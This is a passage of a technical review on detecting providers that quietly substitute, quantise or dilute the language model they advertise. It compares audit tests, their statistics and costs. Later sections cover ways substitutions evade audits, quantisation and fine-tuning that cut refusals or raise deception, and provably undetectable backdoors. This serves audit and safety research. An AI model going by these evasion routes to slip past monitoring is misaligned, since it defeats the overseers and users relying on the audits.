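Whether a difference between hosts is a breach depends on the rule. In five of the 14 pairs, the hosts advertised different precisions. For example, IRIS easily distinguished DeepInfra's 4-bit version of a DeepSeek model from a rival's 8-bit version. If a rule prohibits 4-bit weights, IRIS detected an openly declared violation; if the rule permits them, it raised a false alarm. In another four pairs, both hosts advertised 8 bits, yet IRIS separated two of these pairs perfectly. The researchers attribute such cases to differences in the hosts' low-level software, which few rules would forbid. The other five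 pairs each included a host that did not state its precision.

Researchers disagree about which lower-precision versions count as substitutions. Cai and colleagues count an undisclosed 8-bit version as one, and *IMMACULATE* (2026), which proposes a way to audit providers with their cooperation, also classes serving an 8-bit version as malicious. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) allow an 8-bit version published by the model's developer but treat a 4-bit version from the same developer as a substitute. A statistical test can't settle this, so a rule has to state which precisions it permits. For a safety audit, the natural choice is to permit the versions the auditor has tested, which might mean auditing both the 16-bit and the 8-bit weights.

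Without such a rule, a sensitive test will fail a large part of the market. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) compared six third-party services with a model's official API and found that all six differed, but could not establish whether the cause was the weights, the precision or the settings. Parikh tested 96 endpoints of 13 open models on OpenRouter, and 22 gave answers significantly different from those of other hosts of the same model. Yet 92 of the 96 resembled the advertised model more than any of the 93 others in the study.

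Of the four that did not, one was probably the right model with its reasoning switched off, and two remained unresolved. The fourth, sold as Llama 4 Maverick, was Google's Gemma 4. It usually identified itself as Gemma 4 and billed exactly as many tokens per message as other hosts of Gemma did. The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official 8-bit release but did not address the token counts. The endpoint later disappeared from OpenRouter. Parikh could therefore confirm a substitution in only one of the 22 endpoints that differed from their peers.

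### Why a wider margin is not enough

The simplest remedy would be to keep one reference and allow larger departures from it. Lu and colleagues tried this with coding agents, programs that use a model to write and test software. They defined nine legitimate ways to serve Qwen3.5-27B, varying its sampling settings, reasoning, system prompt and precision. They measured how far each moved the agent's behaviour from the default, in standardised units. Three legitimate versions were 4.6 to 13.5 units away, while three altered models, including the 4-bit one, were only 1.7 to 3.1 away. A limit wide enough to accept every legitimate version caught none of those three altered models and only 26% of substitutes overall.

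Asking more questions makes the problem worse, because if an honest endpoint differs even slightly from the reference, enough data will reveal the difference and the endpoint will fail. When Lu and colleagues used four times as many coding tasks, the false-alarm rate of a test against the default version rose from 24% to 37%. Testing against all the legitimate versions kept the rate below 4%.

Existing tests also failed honest services in this study. Model Equality Testing, the rank-based test and IRIS failed every service that had reasoning switched off. KBF, which best met the conditions for a milk-style test, failed an honest service in 67.5% of audits when the service used the developer's own preset for reasoning. KBF's result of no false alarms in 44 retests therefore applies only while the endpoint's settings resemble those at enrolment.

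### A limit set by the worst legitimate configuration

*API-TAIL* is a test designed for endpoints with unknown settings. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, start from the observation that a change of settings tends to shift all of an endpoint's answers together, whereas dilution adds a few answers that don't fit with the rest. Their test removes the common shift and then counts the misfits. It needs only the text of the answers, but the auditor must have the genuine weights. It works in four steps:

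1. Score each answer by how surprising it is under the advertised model. The *surprisal* of a token is minus its log-probability, so unlikely tokens have a high surprisal. At each position t, the model's own probabilities also give the surprisal to expect on average, H_t, and its variance, σ_t². If the actual surprisal is s_t, the answer's score is z = Σ(s_t − H_t) / √(Σσ_t²).
2. Fit one temperature to the whole batch of answers. The program recalculates the scores at every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01, and keeps the one at which they add up to nearly zero.
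3. Count the answers that still score above 3.
4. Compare this count with a limit. To set it, the auditor generates answers from the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and simulates 2,000 honest audits of each. For each configuration, the auditor finds the 95th percentile of the count, which is the value that 95% of the simulated audits do not exceed. The highest of these percentiles is the limit.

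Suppose an answer should have a total surprisal of 30 on average, with a variance of 36 and so a standard deviation of 6. An answer with a surprisal of 33 scores 0.5, which is ordinary. One with a surprisal of 51 scores 3.5, so it adds one to the count.

Fitting the temperature removes most of the effect of an honest provider's settings without hiding answers from a substitute model. In one experiment, replacing 10% of the answers raised the fitted temperature only from 0.85 to 0.87, so the substitute's answers still stood out. Without fitting, the limit had to be high enough to allow every legitimate temperature, and the test lost all its power in three of the four main settings.

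The legitimate configurations include several temperatures and cut-offs, a default system prompt, 8-bit and 4-bit weights, and five combinations of penalties on repeated tokens. If scores followed a bell curve, about 0.13% of answers would score above 3, or roughly one answer in every four batches of 200. The limits were much higher, between 5 and 8 such answers per batch, because some of these configurations make even the genuine model produce odd text.

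### How this differs from the rule for milk

The British limit for milk, three standard deviations below the national average, should fail only about 0.14% of all genuine samples. The rate for a particular farm may not be that low, because a herd whose milk naturally has a small FPD will fail more often than others. API-TAIL's rule allows more false alarms, in up to 5% of audits (1.64 standard deviations on a bell curve), but it applies that ceiling to each configuration separately instead of to the average of them all.

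A dairy could do the same by setting its limit to suit the herd with the smallest natural FPD. The two Czech herds that Hanuš and colleagues sampled averaged 532 and 520 m°C. If the limit suited the second herd, the first herd's owner could add about 2.3 percentage points more water than the second's before failing. Similarly, a limit that accommodates a heavy repetition penalty lets a cheat who uses ordinary settings substitute a few answers without failing.

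Setting the limit so that even the most unusual honest case passes makes more sense for endpoints than for milk. The freezing point of a cow's milk changes from day to day, so a farm that fails by bad luck will probably pass the next test. A provider's settings stay the same until someone changes them, so if the limit were based on the average configuration, a provider with unusual but legitimate settings could fail every time.

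Fitting the temperature resembles the Swiss proposal to recalculate the milk limit every month, which corrects for changes that affect all farms at once. It has the same weakness, because the fit would hide a real deterioration that affected every answer in the way a higher temperature does.

### How well it worked

Mei and colleagues tested API-TAIL on 26 honest endpoints, 17 for Qwen3.8-27B and nine for Gemma-4-31B. They used short answers of up to 30 tokens at a fixed temperature, and long answers of up to 400 tokens with whatever settings the provider used by default. To measure power, they mixed answers from a real substitute into answers that they had generated with the genuine weights. The main substitute for Qwen was the previous release of the same size, and for Gemma it was a sibling that uses only some of its weights for each token. The table gives the results for 200 requests,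 of which the substitute answered 10%:

| Advertised model and answers | Limit (answers above 3) | Highest false-alarm rate of any endpoint | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, short | 7 | 3.5% | 0.33 |
| Qwen, long | 5 | 0.2% | 0.69 |
| Gemma, short | 8 | 0.3% | 0.89 |
| Gemma, long | 5 | 6.9% | 1.00 |

Each audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one chip. Less closely related substitutes were easier to catch, and power was at least 0.69 in 13 of the 16 combinations of substitute and setting.

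When Qwen's developer served the previous release on its own platform, API-TAIL had zero power to detect it in long answers at a 10% share, even with 400 requests. At a 25% share, power was at most 0.07. The 0.69 in the table is for the same release served by another host, so detection can depend on how a substitute is served as well as on which model it is.

The test's low false-alarm rates depend on the auditor anticipating what honest providers do. When the researchers removed the penalties from the list of legitimate configurations, the developer's own Qwen endpoint failed 26.9% of audits with short answers. They had included penalties because they had found in an earlier study that this endpoint applied one. The list also contained a default system prompt, but not the prompt that one host openly adds. The researchers left that host out of the 26, and it failed 79% of audits with short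 answers and 99% with long ones.

Mei and colleagues set limits for Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test using the same legitimate configurations. Both tests had zero power against 10% substitution in short answers. The researchers all work for TokenRhythm Technologies, the company behind API-TAIL, so they were comparing their own method with adapted versions of its rivals. In the main comparison, Model Equality Testing got two answers per prompt instead of its usual ten, but a separate check with ten also found zero power.

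The older tests can still help detect full substitution. When Lu and colleagues recalibrated Model Equality Testing for several legitimate configurations, it perfectly separated every substitute from five commercial models. But it did worse than chance against a version of Qwen3.5-27B altered to stop refusing requests, the kind of change a safety auditor would most want to catch.

*CertClaim*, the method that Lu and colleagues propose, compares a service with each permitted configuration in turn instead of using a shared limit. The service fails only if none of the configurations explains all the evidence. Allowing one provider to use a repetition penalty therefore doesn't loosen the test for a provider with ordinary settings. In the researchers' own experiments, the false alarm rate was consistent with the intended 5% in all 18 settings, and the average AUC was 0.992. But the auditor has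 to run the genuine model on coding tasks in every permitted configuration beforehand and then combine several measurements, which is much more work than comparing one number with a fixed limit.

### How often a flag would be right

Even with a well-placed limit, whether a failed test is good evidence of cheating depends on how common cheating is. If a share π of endpoints cheat, and the test has power β and false-alarm rate α, the share of flags that are right is

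πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α).

With API-TAIL's power of 0.69 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the share of flags that are correct depends on how many endpoints serve a substituted model. If a quarter of 1,000 endpoints do, which is close to the share that KBF flagged among resellers, the test flags about 173 of those 250 and 38 of the 750 honest endpoints, so about 82% of flags are correct. If only one in a hundred does, which matches the one confirmed substitution among the 96 endpoints that Parikh tested, the test flags about seven of those ten and 50 of the 990 honest endpoints, so only about 12% of flags are correct.

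More power would hardly help in the second case. Even if the test caught every cheat, only 17% of its flags would be correct, because most flags come from honest endpoints. Lowering the false-alarm rate to the 0.14% intended for milk would raise the share of correct flags to 83%, if the test kept its original power.

API-TAIL achieved a false-alarm rate below 5% for most honest endpoints, but 5% is realistic for a whole market. Mei and colleagues report results for 21 Qwen endpoints, including four they had set aside for using 4-bit weights or adding a system prompt. With long answers, the false-alarm rate averaged 4.7% across all 21. Almost all of that came from the one host with its own system prompt, and the other 20 averaged about 0.01%.

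Repeating the test will not clear a host that fails 99% of audits because of its system prompt, since it will fail the second one too. If false alarms occurred at random, repeating the test on every flagged endpoint would help, and flags confirmed by a second failure would be right about two thirds of the time, even if only one host in a hundred cheated. Raising the limit far enough to pass this host would greatly reduce the test's power to detect cheating by the others. Requiring providers to declare their system prompts, and adding these to the list of legitimate configurations, would be more effective. If that brought this host into line with the other 20, nearly every flag would be right.

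With long answers, five Gemma endpoints that used 4-bit weights failed between 2% and 53% of audits. Most of them also ignored the requested temperature, so precision may not be the only cause. Whether these failures count as false alarms or correct detections depends on whether the rule permits 4-bit weights. If it does, four of the five endpoints have false alarm rates far above the intended 5%.

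## How small a substituted share can be detected, and at what cost?

Added water spreads through the whole tank, so one small sample contains the same share of water as the rest. But each answer from an endpoint comes entirely from either the audited model or a substitute. If the substitute answers 10% of requests, an auditor who sends a single request will get an answer from the audited model nine times out of ten.

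The chance of getting at least one substituted answer in m requests is 1 − (1 − ε)^m, where ε is the substituted share. Raising this chance to 95% takes 29 requests if the share is 10%, and 299 if it is 1%. These figures apply only if the auditor can recognise a substituted answer with certainty. Different models often give similar answers, and the auditor may then need thousands of requests.

### Averages and rare answers

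A diluted endpoint serves the mixture Q = (1 − ε)P + εR, where P is the advertised model's answer distribution, R is the substitute's, and ε is the substituted share. Suppose a test scores each answer and averages the scores. If the two models' average scores differ by D, dilution moves the endpoint's average by only εD.

Chance also moves the average, by about σ/√m, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. To detect the dilution, εD has to be a few times larger than σ/√m, so the number of requests must grow in proportion to 1/ε². With a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 95%, it is roughly

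m = 10.8 × σ² / (ε²D²).

If the two models' averages are one standard deviation apart, detecting full substitution takes 11 requests, but detecting a 10% share takes about 1,100.

A small share is much easier to detect if the substitute sometimes gives answers that the genuine model never gives. One such answer is then enough to fail the endpoint. If the substitute gives them at a rate q, the chance of seeing none in m requests is (1 − εq)^m, which is at most exp(−εqm). To keep the chance of missing the substitution below δ, the auditor needs

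m = ln(1/δ) / (εq).

Here the number of requests grows as 1/ε, so halving the share only doubles it.

This advantage disappears if the genuine model also gives such answers occasionally. The auditor must then compare averages again to decide whether the answers have become slightly more common, and the number of requests again grows as 1/ε². Zhang, Zhang and Qin prove both results and show that the smaller number of requests is enough only if the genuine model's rate of such answers is small even compared with ε.

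### How IRIS counts atypical answers

IRIS, their random-string test, looks for such answers. Its six main prompts request a coin flip, a digit, a whole number from 1 to 100, 8 or 16 random zeros and ones, or eight random digits. The biases it relies on can be large. The open model gpt-oss-120b, with its reasoning at the lowest setting, began 41% of its random digit strings with 274, compared with 0.1% expected from a fair generator.

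To look for dilution, IRIS works as follows:

1. The auditor collects about 100 answers to each prompt from the reference and from each model that might be the substitute.
2. A program describes each answer by features such as how often each digit appears and how long the runs of repeated digits are. It uses these to train a classifier, which estimates the probability that an answer came from the reference. The answer's score is minus the logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 0.5 gives a score of 0.7 and one of 0.01 gives 4.6.
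3. The program sets a cutoff that few of the reference's own answers exceed, for example 5%. Any answer above it counts as atypical.
4. From the rates of atypical answers for the reference and the substitutes, the program works out how many requests each prompt would need to detect the smallest share of interest. It picks the cheapest prompt and fixes the number of requests before the auditor contacts the suspect endpoint.
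5. The auditor sends the prompt that many times. The endpoint fails if it gives more atypical answers than chance would explain.

Fixing the number of requests beforehand lets everyone know what the audit will cost and prevents the auditor from continuing until an honest endpoint fails by chance. A sequential test instead uses stricter mathematics so that the auditor can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. When Zhang, Zhang and Qin tried one on a 30% substituted share, it stopped after an average of 28 requests for one substitute and 68 for another. It failed 0.45% of honest streams.

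### The added-water formula again

The rate of atypical answers also gives an estimate of the share. Let a be the reference's rate, q the substitute's, and f the rate measured on the suspect endpoint. In a mixture, f = (1 − ε)a + εq, and therefore

ε = (f − a) / (q − a).

For example, if a is 5%, q is 42% and f is 12.4%, the estimated share is 7.4/37, or 20%.

The formula for added water has the same form. Replacing the rates with freezing-point depressions (FPDs) gives (observed FPD − reference FPD) / (FPD of water − reference FPD). Water's FPD is zero, so this simplifies to (reference FPD − observed FPD) / reference FPD, the formula dairies use.

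A dairy knows it is looking for water, but an auditor seldom knows which model the provider has mixed in, and so doesn't know q. IRIS then assumes the largest possible value, q = 1, which gives a minimum for the share. In the example, the minimum is 7.4/95, or about 8%, well below the true 20%. If the substitute gives atypical answers only as often as the reference does, q equals a and the formula fails, as the milk formula would for whey, however many requests the auditor sends.

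When the substitute was a known one, IRIS estimated its share at 11%, 20%, 30% and 50% on average in mixtures with true shares of 10%, 20%, 30% and 50%. For an individual pair of models, the estimate was typically off by about four percentage points.

### A worked example: a quantised model on a tenth of requests

Zhang, Zhang and Qin tested IRIS on a small Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights, using its 16-bit version as the reference and a 4-bit version as the substitute. When asked for 16 random zeros and ones, the 4-bit version gave atypical answers 42% of the time. By the simple formula, detecting a 10% share with a 5% chance of missing it takes ln(20) / (0.1 × 0.42), or about 72 requests.

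That figure is too optimistic for an actual audit, because the cutoff classes about 5% of honest answers as atypical. An honest endpoint would give three or four such answers in 72 requests. If one atypical answer were enough to fail an endpoint, more than 97% of honest endpoints would fail.

The IRIS paper does not include the following binomial calculation, which holds false alarms to 5%. With a 10% substituted share, the rate of atypical answers rises from 5% to 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 42% = 8.7%. Detecting this increase with 95% power takes about 500 requests. With only 72, the power would be 29%.

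The same kind of calculation gives the approximate number of requests for other shares, again with at most 5% false alarms and a power of 95%:

| Substituted share | Every substituted answer is recognisable | 42% of substitute's answers are atypical, none of reference's | 42% of substitute's answers are atypical, 5% of reference's | Average score, models one standard deviation apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
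| 30% | 9 | 24 | 80 | 120 |
| 10% | 29 | 72 | 500 | 1,100 |
| 5% | 59 | 143 | 1,800 | 4,300 |
| 1% | 299 | 714 | 39,000 | 108,000 |

The auditor could raise the cutoff until the reference's answers almost never exceed it, but confirming this would take many reference answers. For 72 requests, fewer than 0.07% of the reference's answers could exceed the cutoff. Even if none did in testing, the auditor would need more than 4,000 answers to establish that the rate is this low with 95% confidence.

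A substitute that differs more from the reference takes fewer requests to detect. For the model with 4 billion weights, every answer from the 4-bit version was atypical, so detection takes 30 requests by the simple formula and about 100 by the binomial calculation.

In principle, log-probabilities should come closest to the ideal in the table's second column. They vary so little between requests to an unchanged model that a single reply from another model should stand out, so about 30 one-token requests might reveal a 10% substituted share for a small fraction of a cent. However, the published log-probability test averages its readings instead of looking for individual replies that stand out, and most endpoints don't return log-probabilities.

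### What IRIS detected on commercial models

Zhang, Zhang and Qin collected answers from 17 models through OpenRouter and mixed them to imitate diluted endpoints. Each model served in turn as the advertised one and each of the others as its substitute, which makes 272 pairs. They set aside 54 pairs whose rates of atypical answers were too close together. With 80 requests per audit, the results for the other 218 were:

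| Substituted share | Average power | Pairs detected at least 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.11 | 0% |
| 10% | 0.30 | 1% |
| 20% | 0.67 | 31% |
| 30% | 0.85 | 64% |
| 50% | 0.96 | 87% |

With 80 requests, IRIS usually detects a 30% share but usually misses a 10% share. Its average false-alarm rate was 1.7%. *API-TAIL* detected a 10% share more often, with a power of at least 0.69 in most of its trials, but it used 200 requests.

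The paper also reports that IRIS detects shares of 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% in about 64, 32, 16 and 8 requests, so the number of requests scales as 1/ε. These figures come from ranking honest and diluted endpoints against each other, which doesn't require a limit. They show how much information the answers contain, but an auditor who must fix a limit beforehand should use the table.

Nearly all of the 54 excluded pairs involved one of five advertised models, including GPT-4.1, whose random strings are not distinctive enough to reveal a substitute. If the excluded pairs count as failures, IRIS reliably detected a 30% substituted share in only about half of all 272 pairs.

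False-alarm rates also varied between pairs, from zero for half of them to 56% for the worst. A stricter version of the test reduced the average false-alarm rate to 0.65% but lowered the power at a 30% share from 0.85 to 0.78. One pair still had a false-alarm rate of 39%, because the reference had given no atypical answers in the sample used to set the limit, but 6.2% of its later answers were atypical. When Fang and colleagues ran IRIS on 16 honest endpoints, with 64 requests each, four failed.

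Planning the number of requests worked less well in practice than in theory. In one trial, IRIS calculated how many requests it would need to detect a 30% share 90% of the time, an average of 112. With that many requests, it detected the share 73% of the time on average, and reached 90% for fewer than one in five model pairs. The researchers attribute the shortfall to the small samples used for planning, about 33 answers per model. Larger samples would presumably fix much of it.

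All these figures assume that the endpoint chooses a model afresh for each request. In Anthropic's 2025 incident, misrouted users tended to stay on the wrong server, so an auditor might have seen either no misrouted answers or many. Zhang, Zhang and Qin simulated such persistent routing for one pair of models with a 30% substituted share. When the endpoint switched models about every 16 requests, the test's power with 80 requests fell from 1.00 to 0.77, because they amounted to about five independent draws. The 95% confidence interval for the share then contained the true value 35% of the time. Spreading the requests over several accounts and days should help.

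### What KBF detected

KBF, the test based on obscure facts, also has a version for partial substitution. It sends up to ten questions in one request, so that a single model answers the whole batch. The auditor already has each batch's share of mismatches from an earlier check of the genuine model. The suspect model then answers every batch twice. Each time, the batch scores +1 if its share of mismatches is higher than in the earlier check, −1 if it is lower and 0 if it is the same.

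If an endpoint serves only the audited model, its total should be near zero. The program calculates the probability of getting a total at least as large as the observed one by chance, treating each of the three sets of answers to a batch as equally likely to be the reference. The endpoint fails if this probability is below 5%.

Fang and colleagues tested detection on eight pairs of models by mixing answers they had already collected. For cheap substitutes, detection reached 95% at shares between 15% and 34%, depending on the pair. Substitutes in the same class as the advertised model were harder to detect and required shares of 22% to 55%. The second round of answers lowered the share needed, from 34% to 23% in the case of Claude Opus 4.6 diluted with Kimi K2.

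These simulations reused stored answers, so they leave out some of the variation in a live audit. Batching the questions also limits what KBF can detect. The 224 questions for Claude Sonnet 4.6 fit into about 23 requests. If a substitute answers 10% of requests, there is a 9% chance that all 23 go to the genuine model, and one round would then find nothing however different the substitute was. Sending each question separately would give many more independent draws. This works for full substitution, but Fang and colleagues did not test it for partial substitution.

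KBF estimates the substituted share with the same formula as IRIS, using mismatches instead of atypical answers. If the substitute is unknown, KBF calculates the share for each of several candidates and reports the range.

### What an audit costs

The tests are cheap enough that API charges hardly matter:

| Test | One audit | API charges | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| KBF | One round of all questions | $0.24 for Claude Opus 4.6, $0.67 for GPT-6 Astra | $0.31 to $2.17 to build a flagship model's question set |
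| API-TAIL | 200 requests | $0.01 to $0.16, plus two to eight minutes on one chip | A copy of the model's weights |
| IRIS | 80 requests | Roughly $0.11 for GPT-6 Astra, or up to $2.80 with reasoning | About 100 answers per prompt from each model |

The charges for IRIS are estimates based on the prices that Fang and colleagues recorded for GPT-6 Astra, which were $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. The lower estimate assumes about 35 input tokens and 20 output tokens per request. The higher estimate applies if the model can't switch off its reasoning and uses all 700 tokens that IRIS allows in that case.

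At these prices, an inspector could make weekly checks of 20 endpoints that sell GPT-6 Astra, with two rounds of KBF per endpoint and one fresh check of the reference, for about $1,400 a year. Detecting a 1% share might take 39,000 short requests, which would cost about $50. A cheating seller saves less when the substituted share is smaller, so catching shares of a few percent may not be worth much trouble if money is the only concern, but it might be if the substitute is less safe.

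References need to be updated because developers' own endpoints change. Fang and colleagues retested 16 models against their original KBF answers for two months. All 16 still matched after seven weeks, but by the ninth week Qwen3.5-397B disagreed with 7.8% of its stored answers, up from 1.7%, and failed. They found the same change on the official API. After about six months they retested 11 models, and ten passed. GLM-5 failed because its disagreement rate had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%.

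An honest reseller of GLM-5 would therefore have failed an audit that used the old answers. GPT-4.1-nano disagrees with about 75% of the answers stored for flagship models. If the auditor had suspected it as the substitute, the share formula would have given a substituted share of (16.5 − 4.2) / (75 − 4.2), or 17%, from drift alone, even though nothing had been substituted.

Small errors in the reference matter more as the share gets smaller. In the quantisation example, an honest endpoint that gives atypical answers 6% of the time instead of 5% would appear to have a substituted share of 2.7%. With 39,000 requests, the test would almost certainly fail it. Variation in honest endpoints, rather than cost, therefore limits how small a share an auditor can detect. Retesting the reference alongside the suspect endpoint removes the error caused by drift, and for KBF this requires at most one extra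 round of questions.

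## Which changes would such a test miss?

Sending the model more requests makes a measurement more precise, but it can't reveal a change that leaves the measured number unchanged. The freezing-point test for milk misses added whey for that reason. It also misses water that a cheat has masked with sugar, or that a driver adds after the tester takes a sample. Tests of language models have the same three weaknesses.

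### Safety changes that general scores miss

A safety audit measures, for example, how often a model refuses harmful requests or deceives its user. Several studies from 2026 found that quantisation can change these behaviours while barely changing general scores.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 45 quantised versions of six small models with the most precise version of each. In nine, the quality of ordinary answers changed by no more than 2 percentage points, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of the nine were among the 11 versions made with GPTQ or AWQ, two popular ways of quantising to 4 bits. Companies often skip the safety tests if quality has held up, so they would have approved all nine.

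The most extreme results need some caution. Llama 3.2 1B had the two largest falls in refusals, but its quality score, which measures how close answers are to reference answers, rose by more than 8 points after quantisation. Rounding a model's weights shouldn't improve it, so the score may be a poor guide to this model's quality. The results for larger models are less extreme and easier to believe.

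Two other studies found the same pattern with different tests. Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026), in *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, gave five models medical examination questions and 450 harmful medical requests. Qwen2.5-7B kept its accuracy best of the five at 4 bits, yet it lost more than a sixth of its refusals. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, found that Qwen3-4B complied with more deceptive requests at 4 bits, although it followed ordinary instructions about as well as before. With 300 prompts per test, that increase is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the model also lost 4.4 points on a broad knowledge test and 8.3 on a test of requests from real users, so an auditor who chose either test might have noticed a change.

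Further training can have a similar effect. In *emergent misalignment*, a model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models in this way on 13 datasets. They measured eight kinds of misbehaviour on questions outside the training topic, and tested general ability in science, school mathematics and instruction-following. In six of the models, average ability changed by no more than 1.7 points, yet five of those six misbehaved clearly more often. Deception increased the most. Control models trained on the same prompts with good answers showed almost no increase in misbehaviour.

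The sixth, Qwen3.8-27B, hardly changed. The researchers suggest that their training method, LoRA, reached only part of its unusual architecture. Some of the other models would have been easy to catch another way, because their answers became less coherent. The share of coherent answers fell by 27 points in Qwen3-8B, but by only 1 point in Gemma-4-31B.

The table shows the clearest cases from these studies:

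| Model and change | General score | Safety behaviour | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4 bits | Closeness to reference answers: unchanged | Refusals of harmful requests: down 20.9 points | Kadadekar |
| Mistral 7B, 4 bits | Closeness to reference answers: down 0.3 points | Refusals of harmful requests: down 12.3 points | Kadadekar |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4 bits | Medical examination: 59.6% to 58.9% | Refusals of harmful medical requests: down by 17.8% of the original rate | Twagirayezu and Mitra |
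| Qwen3-4B, 4 bits | Following instructions: 83.3% to 82.3% | Compliance with deceptive requests: 42.7% to 53.7% | Agnihotri and colleagues |
| Gemma-4-31B, narrow training | Average of three tests: up 0.3 points | Deception: up by 42.5% of the largest possible increase | Domingues and colleagues |

The last figure is relative because the models already deceived often before the training. A model that originally deceived in half of its answers would do so in 71% of them afterwards.

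Even harmless training data can make a model comply with more harmful requests. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, trained 138 versions of eight models on such data. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 0.7% to between 34 and 59% after LoRA training on 1,600 ordinary instructions and answers, but stayed below 2% after the same amount of training on mathematics or medical questions. Versions trained on identical data could differ by as much as 26 points because of random choices made during training. A provider that adapts an audited model to a customer's style could therefore invalidate the audit without meaning to.

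### No fixed direction

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, gives reasons to doubt that any general number falls whenever safety does. Rounding to 4 bits had opposite effects on two of the three small models studied. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts in its original form and 34.8% at 4 bits. It had not become better at recognising harm, since it also refused more harmless requests worded like jailbreaks. Qwen2.5-3B became easier to misuse. When Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, the original continued into harmful content 18.0% of the time and the 4-bit version 24.2%.

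Kaya then tested whether the size of the rounding error explained these shifts. Random errors of the same size had almost no effect on average, so the pattern of rounding mattered. When Kaya applied only half of the real error to Llama, the model gave the original model's ordinary answers almost the same probability as before, but its rate of complying with jailbreaks fell by 5.8 points. The 4-bit format that reduced this probability the most had no effect on Qwen2.5-3B's refusals.

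The usual 4-bit format of llama.cpp, a free program for running models on ordinary computers, changed neither model's refusals. It also had little effect in Kadadekar's study, where another model judged the refusals and the refusal rate never moved by more than 2.7 points. A rule that permits or forbids all 4-bit weights would therefore treat very different versions alike.

Quantisation can also restore information that a model was trained to forget. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites research in which quantised models recovered up to 83% of the sensitive information that earlier training had removed. This would matter if an audit had relied on the removal, and a test made up of questions about boiling points would not detect the change.

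### Safety measures outside the model

Some of the behaviour an auditor measures comes from filters and instructions around the model. *RefusalBench* (2026) compared how often models refuse biological research prompts and found by far the highest rate on Anthropic's API. Nearly all of those refusals carried the same safety-policy code, so the study attributes them to the access route rather than to the model's weights. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) also lists "safety wrappers" among the things that vary between hosts of open models.

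A host could remove such a filter without changing the model. Prompts for random digits or obscure facts never trigger the filter, so a test that uses them would give the same result with or without it.

Such a test could also miss changes to instructions that apply in only one product. Chauvin and colleagues recount that modified system prompts reached users of xAI's chatbot Grok on the platform X three times in 2025. Two incidents were blamed on rogue employees and the third on a bad update. Each time, the model would probably have passed a test run through its API.

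### Changes that no such test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, if secure digital signatures exist, someone can plant a hidden trigger in any classifier so that no efficient test of inputs and outputs can find even one input on which the altered and original versions differ. Only someone with the secret key can make inputs that set off the trigger. The proof concerns classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. A provider who only wants to save money has no use for such a trigger, but an auditor worried about sabotage can't rule one out by testing more inputs.

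### Does the test need to measure safety?

If the endpoint serves the audited model with the audited settings, the audit's findings still apply, whatever they were about. The test therefore only has to detect a difference, and any difference is a reason to repeat the safety tests. Dairies use the freezing point in much the same way, to detect added water rather than to measure whether milk is safe to drink.

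The reply works only if the test detects every change large enough to affect safety. Tracking log-probabilities comes closest to this. Chauvin and colleagues removed increasing shares of the weights from five models and found the smallest share whose removal each method detected with an AUC of at least 0.9. Log-probability tracking detected the removal of about one weight in 1,000, the smallest share they tried. The threshold was one in 16 for the algebra questions and half for Model Equality Testing. Tied tokens are nearly as sensitive as log-probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues report that B3IT, which uses tied tokens, detected a single step of further training with an AUC of 0.87.

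The other candidates are much less suitable for this purpose:

- KBF passed every host that served 8-bit or 4-bit weights. That protects honest hosts from false alarms, but a 4-bit model that has lost a fifth of its refusals might pass too.
- LLMmap aims to recognise a model despite small changes, so it is designed to ignore what the reply needs it to detect.
- Model Equality Testing had a power below 0.2, and usually near 0.05, when Cai and colleagues used it to look for 8-bit versions of smaller models.
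- The rank-based test detects hidden prompts that switch off safety rules, but it often misses 4-bit weights and nearly always misses 8-bit ones.

Log-probability tracking was worst at detecting LoRA fine-tuning, the method Cao and colleagues used to produce most of their weakened models and Domingues and colleagues used to train theirs. Cao and colleagues used 1,600 examples, about three times the largest number in the detection experiments, so their changes may well be large enough to detect, but confirming this would require running the test on models like theirs.

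A sensitive test also reacts to harmless changes. When Kaya quantised the three models to 8 bits, only 7 to 35% of their replies stayed identical to the originals', although the rate of harmful replies did not measurably change. In B3IT's commercial trial, eight of 53 endpoints changed within 23 days. At that rate, the average endpoint would change about 2.4 times a year, and a full safety audit each time would be expensive.

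A short check of refusals might be enough in most cases. Kaya put the same 400 jailbreak prompts to the original Llama-3.2-3B and its 4-bit version. Only the original complied on 54 prompts, and only the 4-bit version complied on 13. If quantisation had no effect, a split this uneven would have a probability of less than one in a million. Comparing answers prompt by prompt takes far fewer requests than measuring each model's refusal rate separately.

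Kadadekar proposes an even cheaper test, a score based on how refusals begin and how long they are. Models usually refuse in a few stock phrases, but versions that refused less often began their refusals in more varied ways. The score flagged all nine dangerous versions and a tenth, borderline one, while clearing 23 of the 45 versions. However, Kadadekar chose the cutoff using the same 45 versions, and with only ten cases the true detection rate could be as low as 72%.

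Both checks require the auditor to send harmful requests, and a provider may route such requests to another model, as OpenAI does with suspected cyberattacks. The auditor would then measure the wrong model.

### Restoring or withholding the number

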